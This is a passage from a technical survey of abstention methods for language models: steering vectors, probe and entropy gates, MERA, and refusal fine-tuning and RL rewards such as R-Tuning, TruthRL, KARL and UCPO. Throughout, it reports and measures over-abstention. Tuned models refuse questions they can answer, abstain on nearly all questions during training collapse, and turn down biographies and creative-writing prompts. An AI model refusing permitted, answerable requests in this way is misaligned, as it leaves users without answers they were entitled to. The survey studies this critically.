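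They compared 14 directions from this family in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, for two concepts: whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. Pushing harder along a direction nearly always has a larger effect, so they compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same amount.

For both concepts and in all three models, the best directions for reading lay near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with only 0.60 to 0.89 for plain Δμ. Steering worked best with directions much closer to Δμ, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. This pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In Gemma, the most extreme example, Δμ steers truthfulness well even though it barely reads it (AUROC 0.60).

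Reusing the probe's direction for steering can weaken the effect, by an amount that depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21% to 64% of the effect of Δμ. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, partly because the probe and the steering used different texts. When both used the same texts, the direction at λ = τ had 22% to 54% of the effect of Δμ.

Other work finds the same gap between detection and steering. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports an attempt to stop Llama 3.1 70B from using tools. A probe separated the two relevant kinds of hidden state perfectly, but steering along its direction left average tool use at 1.24, compared with 0.24 when steering along the difference in means. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which a direction that made models refuse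 separated fake from real inputs with an AUROC of only about 0.7, although another direction separated them perfectly.

The concept "unknown", which matters most for abstention, fits the pattern less well. Sadeghi and Becker defined a question as unknown if none of the model's six answers was correct. At equal side effect, the probe's direction raised abstention on uncertain errors by 32 percentage points in Llama, 28 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, compared with 44, 30 and 18 for Δμ. So one direction could serve for both detection and steering in Qwen and Gemma. The labels may help explain this, because the models had abstained on 68% to 92% of the "unknown" questions. Δμ therefore mostly separates questions the model abstains on from those it gets right, which is close to the behavior that steering is meant to produce. Sadeghi and Becker did not try a vector built from wrong answers alone.

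### Uncertain and confident errors

Sadeghi and Becker used this vector to test which wrong answers steering can turn into abstentions. They took 4,000 questions from PopQA about directors, authors, birthplaces and similar facts. The prompt allowed "I don't know" and included an example of that answer to a question about an invented person's father. Each model gave its most probable answer and then five sampled ones.

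An error counted as uncertain if the main answer and all five samples were wrong and at most two samples repeated the main answer. It counted as confident if at least four samples repeated it. The researchers set aside errors that exactly three samples repeated, and kept separate the few questions where the main answer was wrong but a sample was right.

They added Δμ from the last token of the prompt onward, on every question and without a gate. To avoid testing on the training data, they computed the vector on one half of the questions and applied it to the other half. The last three rows of the table follow by arithmetic from the counts and rates:

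| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in abstention on uncertain errors | 44 points (of 180 questions) | 30 points (of 123) | 18 points (of 328) |
| Rise on confident errors | 5 points (of 259) | 4 points (of 83) | 2 points (of 576) |
| Rise on right answers | 7 points (of 845) | 3 points (of 472) | 1 point (of 644) |
| Wrong answers withheld | about 93 | about 40 | about 72 |
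| Right answers withheld | 63 | 14 | 5 |
| Risk among these answers | 34% → 31% | 30% → 27% | 58% → 57% |

Even without a gate, this weak push is more likely to suppress a wrong answer than a right one. It made Llama withhold about three wrong answers for every two right ones, although right answers were nearly twice as common. The much stronger constant pushes described earlier made models abstain on almost everything.

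Risk hardly fell, though, because most of the errors were confident or didn't change under steering. Of Gemma's 576 confident wrong answers, about 564 remained. Stronger steering doesn't solve this, because at four times the strength, abstention rose by 40 points on Llama's confident errors but also by 33 points on right answers.

A random control vector with the same side effect as Δμ raised abstention on uncertain errors by 7 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 1 in Gemma. At every strength, it also raised abstention more on uncertain errors than on confident ones. This suggests that the selectivity comes from how easily uncertain answers change. An answer that varies from sample to sample is probably only slightly more likely than the alternatives, including "I don't know", so almost any disturbance can replace it. Δμ turns more of these answers into abstentions for the same side effect, but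 it doesn't seem to detect which answers are wrong.

Steering also did not help the models find the right answer. On questions where a sampled answer had been right, it corrected 11% of the errors in Llama and 3% in each of the other two models. The random vector corrected 6% in Llama, and 6% and 9% in the others. These groups contain only 33 to 71 questions, so the differences mean little. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a clearer failure, in which steering along the direction of a hallucination probe corrected no answers at any of six strengths in seven models of up to 7 billion parameters. That experiment changed only one position in one layer, so a broader intervention might do better.

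### What the gate saves

Sadeghi and Becker then added the same vector only when a probe fired. The probe read the last token of the prompt, and its threshold was the 90th percentile of its scores on questions the model got right, so it should flag about one right answer in ten. They decided before the experiment that the gate would succeed if it kept at least 80% of the rise in abstention on uncertain errors and lost at most half as many right answers as steering without the gate.

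They also tried a gate that needs no hidden states. It uses the entropy of the first token of the answer,

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t),

where p(t) is the probability of token t. The entropy is low when the model strongly favors one token and high when it spreads its probability over many.

Each cell gives the rise in abstention on uncertain errors, followed by the number of right answers lost:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
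|---|---|---|---|
| Push on every question | 44.4 points, 63 lost | 30.1 points, 14 lost | 18.3 points, 5 lost |
| Push where the probe fires | 28.9 points, 21 lost | 25.2 points, 4 lost | 17.4 points, 4 lost |
| Push where entropy is high | 40.0 points, 29 lost | 22.8 points, 6 lost | 18.0 points, 4 lost |
| Weaker push on every question | 24.9 points, 21 lost | 12.2 points, 4 lost | 15.0 points, 4 lost |

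The probe gate met the standard only in Qwen, where it kept 84% of the gain and lost 29% as many right answers as the ungated push. In Llama it saved two thirds of the right answers that the ungated push lost, but kept only 65% of the gain. Changing the threshold didn't help, because any threshold loose enough to keep 80% of the gain also lost too many right answers. In Gemma the ungated push lost almost no right answers, so the gate had little to save, and whether it met the standard depends on a single question.

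The last row of the table is a fairer comparison, because a developer can also protect right answers by steering less strongly on every question. When both methods lost the same number of right answers, the probe gate raised abstention on uncertain errors by 4 points more than weaker steering did in Llama, 13 more in Qwen and 2 more in Gemma. Gating therefore helps in all three models, but the gain is large only in Qwen.

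The entropy gate did about as well as the probe. It met the standard in Llama but not in Qwen, while the probe did the reverse. Entropy was better at separating uncertain from confident errors, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87 compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for the probe. The probe was better at predicting whether any of the six answers would be right, but only in Llama and Gemma. For this task, a developer could start with the output probabilities and add a probe only if it improves on them.

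It is also unclear whether adding the vector improves on the gate alone. In Llama, entropy was above the threshold for 78% of the uncertain errors and 22% of the confident ones. A plain gate that withheld all flagged answers would have stopped about 197 errors and lost about 85 right answers, or 2.3 errors for each right answer. With the vector, the system stopped about 72 uncertain errors and at most about a dozen confident ones, and lost 29 right answers, which is between 2.5 and 3 errors for each. The ratios are similar, but the plain gate would have stopped more than twice as many errors, including some confident ones that the vector would not have changed. Sadeghi and Becker did not test such a gate, and a stricter threshold would change its results.

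### Moving the probe and the vector to another model

A developer with several models might want to build the probe and the steering vector once and reuse them across the models. Two models' hidden states differ in length and in what each number represents, so Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map M from model A's hidden states to model B's, and a separate map N from B's to A's. They fitted both maps on neutral text only.

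The probe and the vector need different maps. A steering vector is a movement in A's space, so the corresponding movement in B is Mv. A probe is a rule for scoring A's states. To use it on B, one converts B's state to A's space and scores it there:

w·(N h_B) = (Nᵀw)·h_B.

The transferred probe is therefore Nᵀw, where ᵀ denotes the transpose. (Any constant in the map shifts all scores equally and can be ignored.)

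For "unknown", the transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of the target model's own probe's advantage over chance. The transferred vectors produced only 30% to 79% of the rise in abstention on uncertain errors that the target's own vector did. Some of that loss may come from the maps, which fit the test texts less well than neutral text. Even so, building a new steering vector for each model makes sense, while a probe from another model may be good enough.

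Even with perfect transfer between models, the questions that need steering could differ. Depending on the pair, between 9% and 63% of one model's confident errors were also confident errors in the other. Each model therefore needs its own threshold and its own test of which errors the system catches.

### MERA: a push just large enough

A probe gate decides when to steer, but it applies the same steering strength to every flagged question. In *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) calculate the strength for each input. Their method, MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention), tries to make the model give the right answer rather than say "I don't know". "Abstention" here means that the system doesn't steer the model, not that the model declines to answer.

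MERA starts with a linear probe that predicts the model's error, defined as 1 minus the probability the model gives to the right label. If w·h is the predicted error and a is the highest acceptable level, MERA looks for the shortest vector v that satisfies

w·(h + v) ≤ a.

If the predicted error is already at or below a, then v is zero. Otherwise,

v = ((a − w·h) / ‖w‖²) w,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose the limit is 0.4 and w has length 0.1. A predicted error of 0.7 gives v = −30w, a push of length 3 that brings the prediction down to exactly 0.4. For a predicted error of 0.45, a push of length 0.5 is enough. MERA repeats this calculation at every layer and token, with a separate probe for each layer.

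The formula ensures only that the predicted error falls. A push can satisfy the probe without improving the answer, so MERA checks the effect on 210 to 250 labeled questions it has not trained on. It tries ten values of a, and measures how much each changes accuracy. A value qualifies only if the gain exceeds

√( ln(2K/δ) / (2N) ),

where K is the number of values tried, N is the number of calibration questions and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. MERA uses the qualifying value with the largest gain. If none qualifies, it does not steer on that task at all.

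With ten values, 250 questions and δ = 1%, the required gain is 12.3 percentage points, so MERA rejects many small improvements that might be real. This guarantee, like those for gates, covers only the average over inputs from the same pool as the calibration questions. Steering may still turn some right answers into wrong ones or harm the model's other abilities.

The stated margin also looks too small. The proof assumes that each question's score lies between 0 and 1, but steering can change that score by −1, 0 or 1. Because this range is twice as wide, the proof's inequality requires a margin twice as large, about 25 points.

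Hedström and colleagues tested MERA on six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The models classified text messages as spam or not, judged the sentiment of financial texts, answered yes-or-no questions about headlines, and answered two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Reading each model's answers in two ways gave 60 results. Accuracy rose in 24, did not change in 34 and fell very slightly in 2. On the exam questions, it rose in only 3 of 24. In the best cases, MERA removed 87% of the errors.

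Some of the large gains may come from the model switching its default label. Before steering, the chat version of Qwen 2.5 3B got 32.8% of the yes-or-no questions right, and always answering "yes" would have scored 32.5%. With MERA it got about 68% right, and always answering "no" would have scored 67.5%. On spam detection, its accuracy rose from 10.8% to about 88%, while always choosing the more common label would have scored about 86%. A model that switched from always choosing one label to always choosing the other would produce similar figures without judging individual questions any better.

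MERA steers along the probe's own direction. Sadeghi and Becker would expect this to work poorly, but it did better than a version that steered along differences in means, which raised accuracy in only 15 of the 60 results. The two studies are hard to compare because Hedström and colleagues did not equalize side effects and asked models to choose among a few fixed labels. With so few options, changing the predicted error may be enough to change the label the model picks.

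Evidence on MERA in other uses is limited. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) notes that MERA is mainly designed for tasks with labeled answers and doesn't directly address open-ended text. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) compared methods for reducing toxic output and found that, for the same reduction, MERA usually reduced general knowledge more than the paper's own methods did. Hedström and colleagues suggest applying MERA to refusals but did not test this. To adapt it for "I don't know", a developer would have to replace the predicted error with a score for abstention and find the smallest steering adjustment that raises that score far enough.

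### When the edit spoils the signal

Editing hidden states can cause errors in a gate that reads them. If the edit shifts every question's score equally, as adding a constant vector at the same layer does, the developer can move the threshold to compensate. If the shift varies between questions, the ranking of some questions changes, and moving the threshold cannot correct this.

Sadeghi and Becker's gate avoids this problem because it reads the prompt before steering begins. A system that keeps checking new tokens while it steers would read states that the steering has already changed, and so would a gate in a later layer than the edit.

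*You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage in a related system, which edits hidden states to make answers more accurate. Its gate uses a difference in means to judge whether the prompt contains enough information to answer. The editor is a small network that reads the hidden state at five positions in the prompt and adds a vector whose direction and length depend on what it reads. The paper calls this network a "probe", although it edits states instead of classifying them. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the editor acts at layers 12, 16 and 20, and the gate reads layer 18, after the first two edits.

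The editor learned from αNLI, a set of problems that give two observations and ask which of two explanations is more plausible. It raised accuracy there from 50.8% to 72.5% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.5% to 82.4% in the 7-billion one. But the gate became worse at recognizing prompts with too little information, especially in the smallest model. On HellaSwag, a set of problems about how a text continues that neither the editor nor the gate had trained on, the gate's AUROCs were:

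| Model | Without edit | With edit | With edit and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.919 | 0.836 | 0.888 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.922 | 0.891 | 0.908 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.968 | 0.952 | 0.965 |

The repair is a second small network, M, which estimates what the hidden state would have been without the edit. To train it, Luo and colleagues ran the model on each training prompt with the editor on and off, then minimized the average of

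‖M(h_on) − h_off‖².

The gate then scores d·M(h_on) instead of d·h_on, where d is the gate's difference-in-means vector. Training M requires one extra run per training prompt, but no labels for which prompts are answerable. In the smallest model, M recovered 63% of the lost AUROC.

Other ways of improving the model caused the same damage. LoFiT, which adds fixed offsets to the outputs of attention heads, lowered the gate's AUROC on αNLI from 0.962 to 0.784 in the smallest model. LoRA, the weight adapters described earlier, lowered it to 0.811. Although LoFiT's offsets are constant, later layers respond to them differently on each question. Training a new M for each method brought the AUROC back to 0.947 for LoFiT and 0.962 for LoRA. A developer who fine-tunes a model should therefore retest any existing gate, even if the fine-tuning had nothing to do with abstention.

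To test the whole system, Luo and colleagues made four versions of each αNLI problem. One was complete, two lacked one of the observations, and the last had unrelated text in place of both. A system scored a point for the right explanation on the first three and for abstaining on the last:

| System | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never abstains | 37.5% | 56.3% | 62.8% |
| Editor only, never abstains | 59.0% | 62.5% | 66.8% |
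| Gate only | 56.0% | 74.3% | 82.8% |
| Editor and gate, no repair | 69.8% | 76.0% | 88.0% |
| Editor, gate and repair | 75.3% | 80.0% | 85.8% |
| Editor and gate in separate runs | 75.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |

With the repair, one run did about as well as two in the two smaller models. In the largest, the repair lowered the score from 88.0% to 85.8%, because the edit had made the gate's signal clearer on these problems. On HellaSwag, the full system did no better than the gate alone in the smallest and largest models, because an editor trained on αNLI didn't improve their answers.

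These scores overstate how well the gate would work in practice, for two reasons. It abstained on exactly the lowest-scoring quarter of the problems, the same share that called for abstention, but that share would be unknown in a real service. Replacing the observations also leaves traces in the text, and a gate may respond to those rather than to whether the information is sufficient.

Luo and colleagues ran a more realistic test, using human labels of answerability. They applied three editing methods to three model sizes on four sets of questions about passages, and counted both correct answers and correct abstentions. The full system beat the original model in 31 of 36 cases. With the 7-billion-parameter model and their own editor, the score rose from 62.2% to 84.9% on RepLiQA but only from 82.6% to 83.5% on SQuAD 2.0. All five losses came on the full version of MuSiQue. Much of the original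 model's score on that set came from abstaining without intervention, and training the editors only on answerable questions had removed this behavior.

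## Fine-tuning on what the model does and does not know

Researchers have to find out which questions a model can answer before they can train it to answer the one about France and say "I don't know" to the one about the botanist. They usually sample several of the model's answers to each training question, grade them against the correct answer, and label the question "known" if enough are right and "unknown" otherwise.

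Papers differ widely in how often a model must answer a question correctly for it to count as known. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) samples 256 answers per question and labels the question unknown only if all of them are wrong. A model that gets a question right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of getting at least one of 256 answers right, so nearly all such questions count as known, and fine-tuning teaches the model to guess at them. With a single sample, a question that the model gets right 60% of the time has a 40% chance of being labeled unknown, so fine-tuning teaches the model to withhold answers it often gets right.

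### R-Tuning and preference training

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced the approach in a slightly different form in *R-Tuning*. They collected one answer per question from the model. Every training example included the correct answer, followed by a question about whether the model was sure of it. The reply was "I am sure" if the model's own answer had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The trained model answers first and then judges its answer. In a second version, they sampled ten answers per question and labeled as "unsure" the half of the questions whose answers varied most. Later studies usually replace the answer to an unknown question with "I don't know" and still call the method R-Tuning.

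The original tests of R-Tuning used three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons on subjects that the training had covered, and in four of six on other subjects from the same two datasets. These scores don't measure how many right answers a model loses by declining to answer.

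In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions and tested it on that dataset and three it had not trained on: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). They also tested RLKF, a preference-based method. Preference training uses pairs of replies and makes the better reply in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. For a known question, a pair might rank the right answer above an abstention, and for an unknown one, an abstention above a wrong answer. RLKF derives its preferences from answers sampled before training.

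Each cell gives coverage, then risk:

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94%, 59% | 99%, 27% | 100%, 44% | 100%, 18% |
| R-Tuning | 43%, 43% | 64%, 14% | 34%, 19% | 12%, 16% |
| RLKF | 69%, 59% | 77%, 25% | 72%, 40% | 95%, 42% |

R-Tuning considerably reduced risk on the three sets of short factual questions, including the two unseen ones, but it also greatly reduced coverage. On ARC-Challenge, the model abstained on 88% of questions and risk barely changed, so it was choosing which questions to answer almost at random. The share of questions answered correctly fell from 82% to 10%.

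RLKF did worse. It reduced coverage on Natural Questions by a quarter without reducing risk, and it made answers on ARC-Challenge much less accurate. With Qwen 2.5 7B, it nearly eliminated abstention on TriviaQA, where wrong answers rose from 33% to 57% of all questions.

Wei and colleagues found an even weaker R-Tuning effect when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and had it answer without documents. Across CRAG and three unseen datasets, average coverage fell from 85% to 53%, but risk stayed at about 62%. A version trained on CRAG also abstained on 91% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. It solved 2% of all the problems, down from 83% before training, and most of the answers it gave were wrong.

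### Why models learn to abstain too much

One likely cause is that similar questions can get opposite labels. A model may know when one minor botanist was born but not another, and nothing in the wording of the questions indicates which answer it knows. If the model learns to rely on the wording rather than on what it can recall, it will abstain on questions about minor botanists in general.

Labels also go out of date, because training changes what the model can answer. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama only for accuracy on Natural Questions, its right answers rose from 39% to 56%, so many questions that a researcher would have labeled unknown beforehand must have become answerable. Wei and colleagues gave a model an extra reward for abstaining on questions they had labeled unknown in advance. The model gave no fewer wrong answers and slightly fewer right ones, which they attribute to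 the fixed labels.

Models also learn to say "I don't know" easily, because it is the target reply to thousands of training questions, while most facts answer only one. A model can therefore reduce its training error quickly by making the phrase more probable for every question, before it has learned when to use it.

Reinforcement learning has largely replaced both R-Tuning and preference training, partly because it doesn't need labels made in advance. The researcher rewards or penalizes the answers the model gives during training, so the signal reflects what the model currently knows.

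### TruthRL's reward

TruthRL gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so answering is better than abstaining only when p is above one half. If the reward for abstaining is a instead of 0, this threshold becomes (1 + a)/2. Setting a to +0.5 should make the model answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right, and setting it to −0.5 should lower the threshold to 25%.

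TruthRL uses a common training algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of replies to the same question and compares them with one another. Each reply gets an advantage,

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation,

and training makes replies with positive advantages more probable. Suppose a group of eight replies about the botanist has two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The mean reward is −0.25, so the advantages are about 1.5 for each right answer, 0.3 for each abstention and −0.9 for each wrong answer. In general, this reward favors abstaining exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group.

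Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on CRAG. When Llama could use retrieved documents, training lowered its coverage (the share of questions it answered) from 92% to 76% and its risk (the share of those answers that were wrong) from 47% to 26%. The share of all questions it answered correctly rose from 49% to 57%, so part of the drop in risk came from better answers.

Without documents, the method also worked on unseen data. On Natural Questions, Llama's coverage fell from 93% to 75% and its risk from 53% to 41%, while its share of right answers stayed at 44%. On HotpotQA, coverage fell from 88% to 52% and risk from 61% to 36%, while the share of right answers fell by less than one percentage point. Averaged over all four datasets, TruthRL had about the same coverage as R-Tuning (52% against 53%) but a much lower risk (40% against 63%). On GSM8K, TruthRL abstained on only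 3% of problems and got slightly more right than the original model.

### A reward that barely moves coverage

The abstention reward should let a developer choose how cautious the model becomes. It did so on CRAG with documents, where coverage fell from 85% with a reward of −0.5 to 76% with 0 and 66% with +0.5. Zhang and colleagues, who compared trained models with outside confidence thresholds, found little effect when they trained three models with each of these rewards and tested them on three datasets without documents. Coverage varied by less than five points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, coverage rose with the reward instead of falling, from 38% with −0.5 to 46% with +0.5.

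GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain much of this. If a group of G replies contains k wrong answers and no right ones, each abstention in it has an advantage of

√( k / (G − k) ),

and the rewards do not appear in the formula. The same cancellation happens in any group with only two kinds of reply. The abstention reward therefore affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

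Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that the size of the error penalty stops mattering when a model has almost stopped answering. Each group of G responses then contains at most one answer, whose advantage is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. For example, a penalty of 4.5 for errors and 0 for abstentions should make the model answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right, but in these groups training favors answering at anything above 50%. TruthRL's standard reward already has its break-even point at 50%, so its threshold doesn't change.

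### Why a model may stop answering altogether

Che and colleagues also show that training can push a model toward abstaining on everything. They write the model's probability of attempting an answer as σ(v), using the same sigmoid function as a linear probe. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and an abstention earns 0, then the reward changes v in proportion to

σ′(v) · [ (1 + λ)q − λ ], where σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v))

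and q is the probability that the answer is right. The bracket is the average score for answering, so the reward pushes v up on questions worth attempting and down on the others.

Training usually also includes an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the original model. The anchor pulls v back toward its original value v₀ with a force proportional to σ′(v) · (v − v₀). Both forces contain σ′(v), which falls to about 0.001 when the probability of answering is 0.1%. The anchor therefore almost disappears when the model rarely answers, which is when it is most needed.

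The model would still learn to answer the questions it knows if each question had its own v, but all questions share the model's weights. Suppose the model is right 20% of the time on 70% of the training questions and 90% of the time on the rest, and λ is 1. Answering then scores −0.6 on the hard questions and 0.8 on the easy ones, for an average of −0.18, while abstaining scores 0. Training therefore lowers whatever part of v the questions have in common, and the model may stop answering the easy questions before it has learned to tell them apart from the hard ones. Its average reward still rises from −0.18 toward 0 as this happens, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

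They confirmed this on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, using a mix of questions where answering everything would lose points. On 500 held-out questions that the model knew well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of them right. In a control run, the researchers removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 more, and then recovered.

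These experiments made the model choose with its first token whether to answer or refuse, and nobody has shown the same mechanism for refusals in free text. Other results fit the theory only partly. On Natural Questions, where Llama gave more wrong answers than right ones, Gao and colleagues found that TruthRL's reward led to 100% abstention in training at the smallest of three batch sizes. On CRAG with documents, where Llama gave more right answers than wrong ones, coverage (the share of questions answered) settled at 76%. But Qwen gave more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG without documents, and its coverage settled at 34% instead of falling to zero.

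The theory also predicts that coverage will drift toward zero, but in tests by Zhang and colleagues, coverage hardly changed with the abstention reward. It varied widely between datasets, from 20% to 90% with a reward of 0.

### KARL and UCPO

KARL tries to prevent this collapse by adapting the reward to each question. Gao and colleagues found that early in training, most of the response groups that affect how often a model abstains contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, any abstention reward above the reward for errors makes "I don't know" more probable, and these groups outweigh the rest.

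KARL uses each group of replies to estimate whether the model can currently answer the question. If any reply in the group is right, right answers get +1, while wrong answers and abstentions get −1. If none is right, abstentions get +1 and wrong answers get −1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use this adaptive reward and the other half use one that rewards only right answers, so that the model keeps trying to answer. In the second stage, all questions use the adaptive reward.

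This reward favors answering at much lower odds than TruthRL's does. Suppose the seven other replies in a group of eight all attempt an answer. Abstaining earns +1 only if all seven are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − q)⁷. Ignoring GRPO's rescaling, answering is better when

q > (1 − q)⁷,

or when q is above about 20%. As more of the other replies abstain, this break-even point rises, reaching 50% when only one of them attempts an answer.

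In the same tests as before, the coverage and risk for Llama were:

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 46%, 25% | 68%, 9% | 43%, 9% | 82%, 12% |
| KARL | 59%, 28% | 77%, 11% | 67%, 14% | 91%, 12% |

KARL recovered much of the lost coverage, including on the three unseen datasets, while risk rose by at most five points. On BioASQ it answered 58% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for TruthRL and 56% for the original model. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, TruthRL reduced the share of correct answers from 64% to 53%, while KARL reduced it only to 63%.

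For Qwen 2.5 7B on Natural Questions, whether KARL does better than TruthRL depends on the score used. KARL answered 51% of the questions, compared with 17% for TruthRL, but more of the additional answers were wrong than right. The net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is 6.8 points for TruthRL and 2.1 for KARL. Gao and colleagues' own reliability score favors KARL by 51 to 26 because it penalizes abstention more heavily. In the other seven combinations of model and dataset, KARL also had the better net score.

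The model must still abstain sometimes after the first stage. When Gao and colleagues rewarded only right answers throughout that stage, Llama stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not restore it because no abstentions were left to reward. When they used only the adaptive reward from the start, Llama got 36% of Natural Questions right, compared with 43% for the full method.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, adjust the advantages instead. They first examined a fixed reward r for abstaining, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An abstention then has a negative advantage whenever

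P_r / (P_r + P_w) > r,

where P_r and P_w are the shares of right and wrong answers in the group. Zeng and colleagues regard this as a bias against honest doubt in strong models. But the left side is the model's accuracy when it attempts the question, so the condition is just the break-even rule for this reward. The more serious problem appeared with Llama 3.1 8B on hard mathematics, where fixed rewards of 0.5 and 0.8 led to 100% abstention in training.

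UCPO computes the advantages of right and wrong answers without counting the abstentions. It then gives each abstention the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

γ = (1 − P_u) · P_w / (P_u + P_w) − P_u · P_r / (P_r + P_w),

where P_u is the share of abstentions. With two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, γ is about 0.42, so training encourages abstaining. With four right, one wrong and three abstentions, it is about −0.14, so training discourages it. UCPO skips groups that lack either right or wrong answers. The model therefore learns nothing directly from questions it always gets wrong, which are the ones where KARL rewards abstention.

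On five mathematics and science test sets, UCPO reduced Llama's average coverage to 61% and its risk from 81% to 72%. Qwen3 8B's risk fell from 25% to 20%. Zeng and colleagues separately trained the models on general-knowledge questions and tested them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that the models had not trained on. The published scores imply that Qwen's coverage fell to about 71% and its risk from 43% to 32%, while it correctly answered 48% of all questions, down from 57%. Llama answered only about 31% of the questions, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 23% to 11%.

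*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that search for information. Its reward for abstaining is higher on questions the agent is less likely to get right, and it falls when the agent abstains too often across a batch.

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report a confidence c. The reward for c is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A separate reward for right answers keeps the model from scoring well by giving wrong answers with low confidence. After training, the system withholds low-confidence answers, as a gate does. In their tests, a linear probe on the prompt's hidden state supplied the confidence, and coverage on questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model knew well rose from 47% to about 80%.

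### Refusal training with retrieved documents

A model that searches for documents may find the answer to a question it couldn't answer alone, so labels made without documents can be wrong. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested an R-Tuned Qwen 2.5 7B with no documents, with ten irrelevant documents, and with one relevant document among nine irrelevant ones.

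They also tried in-context fine-tuning, which puts documents into the training prompts. In one version, all the documents were irrelevant, and the target was the correct answer if the model knew it without help and "I don't know" otherwise. The table gives over-abstention, the share of questions the model knew without documents but declined to answer, and then coverage:

| Documents in the prompt | Original model | R-Tuning | In-context fine-tuning |
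|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 97% | 11%, 81% | 4%, 90% |
| Ten irrelevant | 36%, 64% | 68%, 28% | 27%, 58% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0%, 100% | 7%, 93% | 17%, 77% |

Irrelevant documents made even the original model decline more than a third of the questions it could answer, and R-Tuning nearly doubled that share. Without documents, R-Tuning reduced coverage by 16 percentage points while risk rose from 59% to 61%. In-context fine-tuning helped most when all the documents were irrelevant, lowering risk from 83% to 42%. But it made the model ignore useful documents more often, and the original model did best when there was a relevant document.

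The effect can also fail to carry over to new questions. In Wei and colleagues' tests with documents, R-Tuning cut Llama's coverage from 92% to 82% on CRAG, the dataset used for the tuning, but the tuned model answered slightly more often than the original on Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

### Removing unknown facts from the training data

The methods so far add abstentions to the training data or reward them. Knowledge-aligned fine-tuning instead removes facts the model doesn't know from the answers it learns to imitate, on the theory that ordinary fine-tuning on such facts teaches a model to guess.

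*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called Recall Rewrite. A stronger model splits each training answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual claim. The model to be trained answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of its five questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get an answer that contradicts it. The stronger model then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

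They trained Qwen 3 4B on 3,468 general instructions and tested it on UnknownBench, which contains equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. FalseQA has false premises, NEC asks about invented concepts, and RefuNQ inserts invented concepts into real search queries. The changes from ordinary fine-tuning to Recall Rewrite were:

| | Precision of refusals | Recall of refusals | Answerable questions refused |
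|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 83% → 74% | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| NEC | 79% → 71% | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| RefuNQ | 68% → 63% | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

The last column follows from the other two. Recall Rewrite refused more unanswerable questions in all three sets, none of which it had trained on, but it also refused about twice as many answerable ones. On FalseQA, it added more false refusals than correct ones.

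The model also became much less informative in longer answers. When asked for biographies of 500 people, it refused 252 times, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning. The share of its claims supported by evidence rose from 36% to 56%, but the number of supported claims fell by half. On WildHalu, which covers a wider range of subjects, supported claims fell by 24%. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, most of them creative-writing tasks that don't call for abstention.

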